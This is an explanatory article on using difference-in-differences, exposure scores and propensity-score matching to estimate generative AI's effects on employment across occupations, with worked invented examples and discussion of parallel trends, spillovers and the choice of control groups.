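# Estimating the effects of generative AI on work by comparing matched occupations before and after its arrival

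## What does a difference-in-differences comparison of occupations measure?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Programmers and customer-service agents spend much of the day on tasks that a language model can attempt, while roofers spend very little. Economists use such differences between occupations to study how the technology affects jobs. They give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work generative AI could do or help with, and then compare changes in employment, pay or hiring in high-scoring occupations with changes in the others.

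Most of these comparisons use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in a control group from the change over the same period in a treated group. The treated group consists of the occupations (in some studies, the workers or firms) that a researcher counts as affected by generative AI. Researchers use the change in the control group to estimate how the treated group would have changed without generative AI. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the physicians Ignaz Semmelweis, in the 1840s, and John Snow, in 1855. It also cites a count for 2018 in which almost a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research's empirical working papers mentioned difference-in-differences.

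### Two simpler comparisons and why they fail

Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls by 5% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. That fall equals the effect of generative AI only if employment in those occupations would otherwise have stayed the same, which is rarely the case. Interest rates rose over the same years, and the labour market was still adjusting after the pandemic. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of these changes with the effect of AI.

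Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations at a single date has a different problem, which is that the two groups differed in size, pay and schooling long before ChatGPT was released. The gap between them in 2025 would equal the effect of AI only if both groups would have had the same outcomes without it, as we would expect if exposure had been assigned at random.

Difference-in-differences compares exposed occupations with a control group, both before and after generative AI arrived. Subtracting the earlier gap between the groups removes their permanent differences, and subtracting the control group's change removes whatever affected both groups equally. The estimate still includes anything besides AI that hit the exposed occupations harder after 2022, such as higher interest rates if they hurt software firms more than construction firms.

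### From potential outcomes to four averages

To say exactly what the method is after, economists assign each occupation two potential outcomes in each period. Let $Y_{it}(1)$ be employment in occupation $i$ in period $t$ if generative AI affects the occupation from period 2 onwards, and $Y_{it}(0)$ employment in the same occupation and period if it does not. Let $D_i = 1$ for treated occupations and $D_i = 0$ for controls. The target is the average effect on the treated:

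$$ATT = E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$$

Payroll records can supply the first term, but nobody can observe the second, which is what programmers' employment in 2025 would have been without generative AI.

The way round this takes a few lines, which *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) sets out one assumption at a time. Add and subtract the treated group's average untreated outcome in period 1, and rearrange:

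$$ATT = E[Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$$

The last term is the change the treated group would have gone through without AI. Parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would then have changed by the same average amount, allows the researcher to put the control group's untreated change in its place. If AI had no effect before its arrival, $Y_{i1}(0)$ is simply what the records show for period 1. If it had no effect on the control group afterwards, $Y_{i2}(0)$ is what they show for that group in period 2. Every term is now observable:

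$$ATT = E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid D_i = 0]$$

The estimator replaces these expectations with sample averages, two for each group.

Here is an invented case, with employment in thousands.

| | Before | After | Change in jobs | Change in % | Change in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 950 | −50 | −5 | −0.051 |
| Other occupations | 2,000 | 2,100 | +100 | +5 | +0.049 |
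| Exposed minus other | −1,000 | −1,150 | −150 | −10 | −0.100 |

The estimate is −5 − 5 = −10 percentage points. If the exposed occupations had grown by 5% like the others, they would have reached 1,050 thousand jobs, and the actual 950 thousand is 9.5% below that. In logs, the estimate is ln(950/1,000) − ln(2,100/2,000) = −0.100, or −10 log points. Exponentiating this gives a ratio of 0.905, which is the same 9.5% shortfall. The percentage-point and percent figures differ because 10 is the shortfall as a percentage of the jobs that existed at the start, while 9.5 is the same shortfall as a percentage of the jobs that would have existed at the end.

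The estimate in the column of raw job counts, −150 thousand, assumes that without generative AI the exposed occupations would have gained 100 thousand jobs, as many as a comparison group twice their size. Parallel trends in counts and parallel trends in growth rates are different assumptions, and here at most one of them can be true. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the choice of scale makes no difference in essentially three cases: treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes does not change over time, or the population is a mixture of a part that meets the first condition and a part that meets the second. Exposure to AI is not random and employment does change over time, so researchers who use logs should justify that choice.

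The estimate also depends on how occupations are weighted. Counting each occupation once gives the effect on the average exposed occupation, whereas weighting by employment gives the effect for the average job in those occupations. Baker and colleagues show how much weighting can change an estimate, using the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Their simple estimate of the expansion's effect on adult mortality is an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 when counties count equally, but a fall of 2.6 when they are weighted by population.

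### The three assumptions

In symbols, parallel trends is

$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the gap between the groups, which would have been equal in both periods without treatment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a simple model in which this condition holds. Untreated employment is the sum of a fixed level for each occupation, a movement common to all occupations, and a remainder whose average does not depend on treatment. Exposed occupations can therefore be larger or better paid than the rest, as long as their average employment would have followed the same trend without treatment. No data can confirm this for the years after 2022, because nobody observes what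 employment in the exposed occupations would have been without the technology. Researchers instead check whether the groups moved together in the pre-period, the time before the technology arrived, which is useful but indirect evidence.

No anticipation means that the coming of AI had no effect before the date the study uses:

$$Y_{i1}(1) = Y_{i1}(0) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } D_i = 1$$

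If employers had already slowed their hiring of copywriters in mid-2022 because they expected generative AI tools, the "before" figure would be too low and the estimate would miss part of the effect. A gap between the matched occupations that opens shortly before the tools arrive can suggest this happened, but an occupation already declining for some other reason would show the same gap. Researchers usually address the problem by setting an earlier cutoff between "before" and "after".

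The third assumption, no spillover, is easy to overlook because the notation already contains it. Writing $Y_{it}(1)$ and $Y_{it}(0)$ presumes that an occupation's employment depends on its own treatment and on nobody else's:

$$Y_{it}(D_1, \dots, D_N) = Y_{it}(D_i)$$

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that generative AI does not affect the comparison occupations. This assumption fails if, for example, a copywriter loses work to AI and retrains for a comparison occupation, such as teaching assistant. Records of people changing occupation can reveal some of these moves, but spillovers through wages, prices and consumer demand may reach every occupation, leaving no unaffected group to measure them against.

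### The regression and the event-study plot

In practice researchers seldom subtract averages by hand. They fit a regression with a fixed effect for each occupation and one for each period:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta \,(D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The occupation effect $\alpha_i$ accounts for everything permanent about an occupation, and the time effect $\phi_t$ accounts for everything that affects all occupations equally. $Post_t$ is 1 after the release of ChatGPT and 0 before. With two periods and the same occupations in both, the least-squares estimate of $\beta$ equals the difference between the two average changes, so the regression is useful mostly for its standard errors.

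With many periods, an event study estimates the gap separately for each one:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \sum_{k \neq b} \beta_k \,(D_i \times 1\{t = k\}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $b$ is the base period, usually the last one before the event, and the sum leaves it out. Each $\beta_k$ is itself a difference-in-differences, equal to the gap between the groups in period $k$ minus the gap in period $b$.

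An event-study plot shows these coefficients in order of time, with a vertical line at the event. The base period is zero by construction, so its position isn't evidence of anything. Points to the left of the line show whether the groups were already drifting apart or together. Points to the right estimate the effect over time, provided the three assumptions hold, and show whether it grows or fades. The bars or shaded bands usually give a separate 95% confidence interval for each period. A claim about the whole path needs wider, "uniform" bands, because with forty monthly estimates, a couple of the separate intervals will probably exclude zero by chance even if every true value is zero.

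Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) drew such a plot in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. It shows employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with the line at November 2022. After that date the curve falls to roughly −18 percentage points by mid-2026. It also moves before that date, most of all around the pandemic. The three economists call their findings descriptive and do not present them as causal estimates.

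A single $\beta$ fitted to many periods is not the average of the event-study points after the event, because it uses the whole pre-period as its baseline, while the points use only the base period. In the Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues get −0.70 deaths per 100,000 by averaging the points and −2.53 from the single coefficient. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2023) shows that the standard regression can give badly wrong estimates when units enter treatment at different times, because it then uses already treated units as controls for later ones. This problem can arise in studies that follow firms as they adopt AI one after another, but not in those that use the release of ChatGPT as the treatment date for all units.

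### A relative estimate

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also shows that a relative decline can be much larger than the fall in total employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is 21 percentage points, which leaves employment in the exposed group 19% below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as the rest. Yet total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of these workers at the start, so their decline reduced the total by about 6%, but growth in the other occupations offset most of that loss.

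It is tempting to multiply the 21-point gap by the 57% share and conclude that AI cost young workers 12% of their jobs. That would be right only if the less exposed occupations would have grown by the same 10% without AI, and the exposed ones along with them. The invented example shows what is at stake. Its four employment figures fit all of the following histories, each with parallel trends in growth rates (effects in thousands of jobs):

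| Growth of both groups without AI | Effect on exposed | Effect on others | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1.7% | −67 | +67 | 0 |
| 8% | −130 | −60 | −190 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −10 percentage points in every row. In the second row, everyone who lost a job in an exposed occupation found one elsewhere. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, warn that such workers enlarge the measured decline when they move into less exposed occupations. Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, gives the general rule that the effect on the treated equals the difference-in-differences estimate plus the spillover onto the controls. In the second row, the effect is −10 + 3.3 = −6.7 points.

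The regression cannot recover the missing piece, and a little algebra shows why. Benjamin Moll's slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* use government spending and regional output; carried over to occupations, the equation reads

$$y_{it} = \alpha + \beta x_{it} + \gamma X_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $x_{it}$ is AI use in occupation $i$ and $X_t$ is average use across the economy. One more unit of use everywhere changes average employment by $\beta + \gamma$. But $X_t$ is the same for all occupations at any one time, so the time effects swallow $\gamma X_t$ and only $\beta$ comes out. Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept.

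The control group may also use the technology. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, study events that reach every unit, as generative AI more or less does. Even with parallel trends and no anticipation, the estimator then gives the effect on the more exposed group minus the effect on the less exposed group. This equals the effect on the more exposed group only if the event had no effect on the less exposed group. If AI raised employment by 2% in the more exposed group and 6% in the less exposed group, the estimate would be −4 percentage points, which could be mistaken for job loss.

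Even if we knew the true effect on the treated, we would not know what happens when everyone is treated. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, imagine an industry in which some suppliers become more productive. Their revenue rises relative to their rivals', so the difference-in-differences estimate for revenue is positive. If all suppliers made the same productivity gain and buyers bought only a little more as prices fell, revenue would fall across the industry. A smaller treated group makes the comparison even less informative about the market as a whole.

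Estimating the total effect requires an economic model as well as the comparison, and models disagree. Albrecht gives the example of the growth of Chinese imports into the United States, where scaling up regional comparisons gave a loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs. Of two later models meant to estimate the missing intercept, one gave a loss of 2.2 million jobs and the other a gain of about 1.5 million.

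*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) estimates that total employment in exposed occupations changed by −1.89 log points, with a standard error of 1.45, which is compatible with anything from a fall of more than 4% to a rise of about 1%. "Total" here means workers of all ages in those occupations, and the change is still measured relative to other occupations with a similar workforce.

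## How are the treated and control occupations chosen?

There is no official list of occupations affected by generative AI, so researchers draw up their own. The estimate depends on this list because any occupation left off it becomes a possible control. Most researchers start with an exposure score.

### Three ways to score an occupation

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the score that most later studies use. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations, and had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge them. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Some tasks meet this test with the model alone ($E1$), others only with further software built on top of it ($E2$). If $E1$ and $E2$ stand for the shares of an occupation's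 tasks in each class, the three versions of the score are

$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5\,E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two in the first class and four in the second, scores 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the version. The choice of version therefore largely determines which occupations count as treated. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% have at least half exposed when added software and other generative models are included. Eloundou and colleagues treat exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and none of the versions separates tasks where the model would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

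The ratings also depend on the rater. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports a test in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The three models' labels matched for only 57–73% of tasks, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. If one model's ratings were uniformly higher than another's, the ranking of occupations would stay the same, and so would any groups based on rank. But a fixed rule, such as treating occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, would still produce treated groups of very different sizes.

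Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink propose another index, which rates how easily developers could train an AI system on a task by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts the task repeatedly and is rewarded for success. Railroad conductors and power plant operators rank high on this index and low on the usual measures of exposure, while musicians and chief executives show the reverse. Changing the index can therefore move an occupation between the treated and control groups.

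Felten, Raj and Seamans published an index in 2021 based on abilities instead of tasks. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI systems have already demonstrated. The index predates ChatGPT, so later changes in employment cannot have influenced it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of the returns to schooling and experience, compares it with a second exposure measure. Management, legal and computer occupations rank near the top of both measures and manual work ranks at the bottom, but a few groups, such as education, rank differently on the two.

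A third kind of score is based on what people actually use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, by the O\*NET task they concern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by their share of these conversations relative to their employment. *Working with AI* (2025) takes a similar approach to 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and adds measures of how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it covered.

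Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, explain why such counts are hard to interpret. The number of chats about task $t$ is

$$C_t = \omega_t \, a_t \, n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and $n_t$ is the number of chats that one use takes. Suppose two tasks have the same adoption rate, but one is five times as common and needs twice as many chats. It will turn up ten times as often in the logs. Sorting the chats is a further difficulty, because the classifier has the text of the conversation but usually not the user's occupation. More than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data land under "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Presumably many of the others were lawyers or researchers working on a document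 of their own, which O\*NET files under a different task.

Observed use is also measured after generative AI arrived, so a fall in employment could help determine which occupations count as treated. For example, a firm that has just cut staff may push its remaining workers to use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) combines the two approaches by calibrating task ratings against Claude use, on the grounds that ratings alone can overstate present exposure. This makes the score more realistic, but also makes it depend on use measured after AI arrived.

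### How well the scores predict use

Bick and colleagues could check the scores against workers' own reports. In four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, they showed employed people the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they performed and which generative AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs.

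They then compared use across occupations with six scores. Two are older. Webb's 2020 score measures the overlap between job tasks and patents, and a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson and others rates suitability for machine learning.

| Score | Basis | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, $\zeta$ | Task ratings, added software at full weight | 50% |
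| Eloundou and colleagues, $\beta$ | Task ratings, added software at half weight | 40% |
| Webb | Patents | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, $\alpha$ | Task ratings, language model alone | 5% |
| Suitability for machine learning | Task ratings from 2018 | 1% |

Half of the variation is a respectable figure, since the survey's own adoption rates contain sampling error. The 2018 score, in the bottom row, has almost no relation to AI use, yet it is one of five alternative scores under which Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a decline among young workers. Such a score should not identify the occupations that AI has affected, unless the harm falls where workers do not use the technology themselves. Its agreement with the other scores is therefore weaker evidence for the finding than it seems.

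The scores are much worse at predicting which individual workers use AI. A worker's detailed occupation accounts for about 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and the Felten index for about 9%. A treated group made up of whole occupations therefore includes many non-users, and the control group includes users. In the American survey, only about 1% of workers are in occupations with adoption rates below 10%. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that exposure strongly predicts use among European workers, but that some workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations also use generative AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) also finds higher adoption in occupations with higher scores in South Korea, where 51.8% of workers use generative AI for work.

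When workers in the control occupations also use AI, the comparison understates its effect by an amount that depends on the gap in use between the groups. If 60% of workers use AI in the treated occupations and 15% in the controls, and the effect on employment is proportional to use, then an 8% reduction in treated employment implies a 2% reduction in the controls. The comparison would give a reduction of 6 percentage points, three quarters of the true effect on the treated occupations.

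The errors in the $\zeta$ scores also follow a pattern, with clerical occupations using AI far less than predicted. Only 8% of receptionists use it, against a predicted 54%, and 30% of customer-service representatives, against a predicted 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, standardised workflows and limited technical skills reduce use in these jobs. Occupations with unexpectedly high use include information security analysts, chief executives and construction equipment operators, the last at 61% against a predicted 20%. Some of these extremes may be noise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a share of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

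An occupation can be treated even if its workers rarely use AI. If a company uses a chatbot to answer customers and hires fewer agents, a survey reaches only the remaining agents, who may never use the chatbot. For studies of job loss, a rating of what AI could do may be the better measure, while workers' own use is more relevant to studies of productivity.

### Cutoffs, quintiles and continuous scores

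Once occupations have exposure scores, the simplest way to form the two groups is with a cutoff. *Practice Makes Perfect* treats the top quarter of occupations on the Felten index as the treated group and the bottom quarter as the control group, and leaves out the middle half. This gives a sharp contrast in exposure, but it also compares the occupations that differ most in other ways. A single cutoff at the median would keep all the data, but it would put some occupations with nearly identical scores in different groups.

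Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compare each with the least exposed fifth, which shows how the differences vary with exposure. The shortfall among workers aged 22–25 is confined to the top two fifths, so it seems to begin at a threshold rather than grow steadily with exposure.

A regression on the score itself assumes a slope from the outset. It has the same form as the regression for two groups, except that $D_i$ is now the exposure score and $\beta$ the change in the outcome per unit of exposure. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that this small change in notation calls for a larger change in assumptions. Ordinary parallel trends now reads

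$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = d] = E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

for every level of exposure $d$. If some occupations have no exposure at all, this is enough to estimate the effect of exposure $d$ on the occupations that have it. It does not allow a researcher to compare occupations at 0.6 with occupations at 0.3 and credit the difference to the extra 0.3. That step needs what they call strong parallel trends:

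$$E[Y_{i2}(d) - Y_{i1}(0)] = E[Y_{i2}(d) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = d]$$

The assumption is that the change in occupations with exposure $d$ must equal the average change that all occupations would have had if they had all had exposure $d$. This restricts how occupations respond to AI, as well as how they would have fared without it.

An invented case shows the difference. Clerks score 0.3 and lose 2% of their jobs to AI, while programmers score 0.6 and lose 10%. Had programmers scored only 0.3, they would have lost 6%. Then

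$$\underbrace{-10 - (-2)}_{\text{comparison: } -8} = \underbrace{-10 - (-6)}_{\text{more exposure: } -4} + \underbrace{-6 - (-2)}_{\text{selection: } -4}$$

Half of the measured difference arises because programmers are more sensitive to AI at any level of exposure. Callaway and colleagues point out that checking trends before ChatGPT cannot reveal this difference in sensitivity, because those trends show only how occupations change without the treatment. *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2026) suggests stating how large the resulting selection term could be and reporting the range of estimates it implies. An estimate of −12 per unit of exposure, with selection of at most 5 in either direction, gives a causal response between −17 and −7. Repeating this calculation with several limits on selection shows how much selection would overturn the conclusion.

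A regression with no declared control group still has an implicit one. Callaway and colleagues show that $\beta$ is equivalent, after rescaling, to a weighted comparison of occupations with above-average scores against those with below-average scores, with the most weight on those furthest from the average. The weights can change the estimate considerably. Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 reform that ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A plain comparison of affected and unaffected hospitals gave an 18% rise in the ratio of capital to labour, which was 50% larger than the estimate from the regression on the dose.

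For a treatment with a few distinct levels, they recommend a separate indicator for each level. A regression on fifths of the exposure score does this, so it doesn't assume that the effect changes linearly with exposure. But it still compares the other fifths with the bottom fifth, whose workers also use AI, and comparing the fourth fifth with the top fifth still requires the stronger assumption.

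### When does treatment begin?

Most studies date the arrival of generative AI to the release of ChatGPT, which is the same for every occupation and was not chosen by any employer. This date is late for programmers, because GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, opened to testers in June 2021 and went on general sale in June 2022. If Copilot had already reduced the hiring of programmers by 1% before ChatGPT appeared, the baseline would include that reduction and the estimate would miss it.

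Moving the start of treatment to June 2022 would capture any early effect of Copilot on programmers, but would also bring the start closer to the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022. The earlier date makes little sense for copywriters and translators, since Copilot was a tool for writing code. A researcher could give programmers their own start date, but would then have to deal with the complications of occupations entering treatment at different times.

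The larger difficulty is that the treatment kept growing as AI improved. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* scores every occupation's exposure at five stages of AI, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that carry out whole workflows. The exposure of customer-service representatives rises from about 50% at the stage of the first ChatGPT to above 80% once models can reason step by step. The study relates changes in these scores to changes in employment between two six-month windows, October 2022 to March 2023 and October 2024 to March 2025. Four of the six months in the first window fall after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline already includes part of any immediate effect, and the estimate mostly reflects what later models added.

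A single before-and-after coefficient averages a growing effect over the whole period. If AI's effect on an occupation builds steadily from zero to −12% over three years, the coefficient is about −6%. An event study shows how the effect grows, but a slow decline after November 2022 is harder than a sudden one to distinguish from a decline that would have happened anyway.

### Whose change stands in for the missing trend?

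The control group is usually occupations with low exposure to generative AI. Subtracting the change in their outcomes from the change in the exposed group's outcomes removes the effect of economy-wide shocks, but not of shocks specific to office work, which makes up much of the exposed group.

Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation helps with that problem. A slump in demand for software should reduce the employment of programmers at every age, so comparing programmers aged 22–25 with those in their forties removes most of its effect. The comparison doesn't remove the effects of shocks that hit young workers harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that when firms of all kinds stop hiring, people looking for their first job suffer most, and those entering exposed occupations are more often 22 or older because more of these jobs require a degree. They doubt that this explains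 the whole gap, since they find a similar one in jobs that do not require a degree. AI may also raise or lower the employment of older workers, in which case the comparison mixes its effects on the two age groups.

With payroll records, a researcher can compare occupations within the same firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include a separate effect for each firm in each month, which absorbs a lost contract or a hiring freeze if it affects the firm's occupations in equal proportion. They include another for each combination of firm and exposure fifth, which absorbs the firm's usual mix of staff. These controls address the possibility that exposed young workers happened to work at firms sensitive to interest rates, but they don't account for shocks to an occupation across all firms. Spillovers may also be strong when comparing occupations within a firm, because a firm that hires fewer analysts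 can spend the savings on technicians, and both occupations are in the comparison.

Another approach compares occupations that use AI about equally but differ in how much of that use is automation, which removes shocks common to computer-based work. The Anthropic index separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user ("automative") from those in which it assists the user ("augmentative"). The researcher has to hold total use constant, because most occupations that rank low on augmentative use hardly use AI at all. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% of Claude conversations in the lowest fifth and 0.09% in the second lowest, against 0.33–0.47% in the other three. They therefore put automation, augmentative use and total use into one regression. The control occupations in this design are also exposed to AI, so if AI creates jobs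 in them, the estimate adds that gain to the treated occupations' loss.

Workers who don't use AI are flawed controls for those who do, even within the same occupation and employer, because users select themselves. Bick and colleagues find that the task a worker is doing explains 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, but adding a separate effect for each person raises it to 44%. Some people are habitual users for reasons that demographic data do not capture, so matching on those data leaves most of the difference in place. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not has the same selection problem, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see problems with measuring adoption and with anticipation. AI can also affect workers who don't use it, since a translator who refuses to use AI still competes with translators who do.

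### Similar controls are more likely to be affected

The more similar the control occupations are to the treated ones, the closer their trend is to the one the treated occupations would have had without AI, but the more likely AI is to affect the controls too. Occupations resemble one another largely because their tasks do, so an occupation much like copywriting probably has a similar exposure score. A copywriter who loses work would also look there first. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, note that because workers move between jobs, an occupation closely linked to highly exposed ones can be more affected than its own score suggests.

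For employment, these two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the exposed occupations have 1 million jobs, the control occupations have 2 million, and both would have grown by 2% without AI. AI's true effect on the exposed occupations is −10%, or 100,000 fewer jobs. If all the people who would have held those jobs find work in the control occupations, employment there rises by an extra 5%. Employment then falls by 8% in the exposed occupations and rises by 7% in the control occupations, so the estimate is −15 percentage points, which overstates the true effect by half.

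| Effect of AI on the control group | Change in exposed group (%) | Change in control group (%) | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | +2 | −10 |
| Absorbs displaced workers (+5%) | −8 | +7 | −15 |
| Loses jobs to AI itself (−4%) | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| Both | −8 | +3 | −11 |

The estimate in the last row is close to the true effect only by chance. If the outcome is pay instead of employment, displaced workers bias the estimate in the opposite direction. They add applicants to the control occupations, which tends to hold down pay there and makes the measured effect on the exposed occupations smaller.

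Displaced workers will not spread evenly across the control occupations. Suppose 600,000 of the control jobs are in occupations similar to the exposed ones and 1.4 million are in distant ones. If 60,000 of the 100,000 displaced workers move to the similar occupations and the other 40,000 to the distant ones, employment rises by 10% in the similar occupations and by 2.9% in the distant ones. The estimated effect is then −20 points with the similar occupations as controls and about −13 with the distant ones, so the distant controls give a less biased estimate in this example.

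But distant occupations are also more likely to have had a different trend. If they would have grown 7 points faster than the exposed occupations even without generative AI, they too give an estimate of about −20. The two control groups then produce similar estimates, but both are wrong by a factor of two. Agreement between control groups is good evidence only when there is reason to think their errors differ.

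### Where comparable occupations run out

A good control group would share the trend of the exposed occupations without sharing their tasks or taking in their workers. American data contain few such occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had this problem when they compared occupations with similar levels of education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%, so that fifth dropped out when they looked only at occupations in which more than 70% of workers have a degree. The second fifth had so few of these occupations that they merged it with the third, which means the "less exposed" occupations in that comparison are moderately exposed.

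Remote work raises the same problem. Only two occupations in the least exposed fifth are teleworkable, meaning that people can do them from home, while nearly all of those in the most exposed fifth are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues again had to merge groups, combining the two least exposed fifths among teleworkable occupations and the two most exposed fifths among the rest. These comparisons depend on unusual jobs. Marriage and family therapists, mental-health social workers and lawyers are teleworkable and have relatively low exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists are not teleworkable and have relatively high exposure. Therapists' employment may be a poor guide to what would have happened to programmers without generative AI.

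A regression that controls for education still lacks the missing occupations, so it assumes that the difference in growth between graduate and non-graduate occupations is the same at every level of exposure, including levels where only one of the two kinds exists. Controlling for college share also reduces precision, raising the standard error on the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 3.6 to 5.3 points for workers aged 22–25. The standard error does not account for the risk that the assumption is wrong.

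Researchers who want control occupations staffed by graduates have to choose from those with moderate exposure to AI, and many people in those occupations already use it. For example, 71% of special education teachers in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI at work, compared with the 39% predicted from the occupation's exposure score.

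## How does propensity-score matching build a control group, and how is balance checked?

The treated group in *Practice Makes Perfect* includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and the control group includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. These occupations differ in schooling, pay and sensitivity to interest rates, so there is little reason to think their employment would have moved in parallel without generative AI. Matching keeps the treated occupations and narrows the control group to the candidates that most resemble them. It replaces parallel trends with a weaker assumption, conditional parallel trends:

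$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 1, X_i] = E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = 0, X_i]$$

Here $X_i$ stands for an occupation's features before generative AI arrived, such as its median wage and its share of graduates. Programmers may have a different trend from waiters, as long as, without generative AI, they would have had the same trend as unexposed occupations with similar pay and schooling.

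Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, use a linear model to show what this gains. Suppose untreated growth depends on one feature the researcher observes, $X$, and one she does not, $\theta$. The bias of the unmatched comparison is then

$$\delta_x \Delta_x + \delta_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

where each $\delta$ is the difference between the groups in the average of that feature and each $\Delta$ is the change over time in the feature's effect on the outcome. If the share of graduates is 40 percentage points higher in the exposed occupations, and all-graduate occupations would have grown 5 points faster than those with no graduates, the first term is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Matching on the share of graduates removes it. Ham and Miratrix find that matching on such baseline features generally reduces bias, except in unlikely cases,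 such as when the two terms had been cancelling each other out.

Matching alone doesn't remove differences between the groups that the features don't record. Heckman, Ichimura and Todd therefore combined it with differencing in a 1997 evaluation of a job-training programme, matching participants with similar non-participants and comparing the changes in their outcomes instead of the levels. Differencing removes permanent differences, including unmeasured ones, while matching removes differences in trend that come from the measured features.

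### One score in place of many features

Exact matching soon runs out of occupations. Five features with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of detailed occupations in the American classification. The propensity score reduces the features to a single number, the probability of being treated given those features:

$$p(X_i) = P(D_i = 1 \mid X_i)$$

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that adjusting for this one number is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed features. The proof depends on a balancing property:

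$$D_i \perp X_i \mid p(X_i)$$

Among occupations with a score of 0.5, half are treated whatever their other features, so the features carry no further information about treatment. They must therefore have the same distribution in both groups at that score. For difference-in-differences, let $m(X_i)$ be the average untreated change for occupations with features $X_i$, which conditional parallel trends makes the same in both groups. Then

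$$E[Y_{i2}(0) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid D_i = d,\, p(X_i)] = E[m(X_i) \mid D_i = d,\, p(X_i)] = E[m(X_i) \mid p(X_i)]$$

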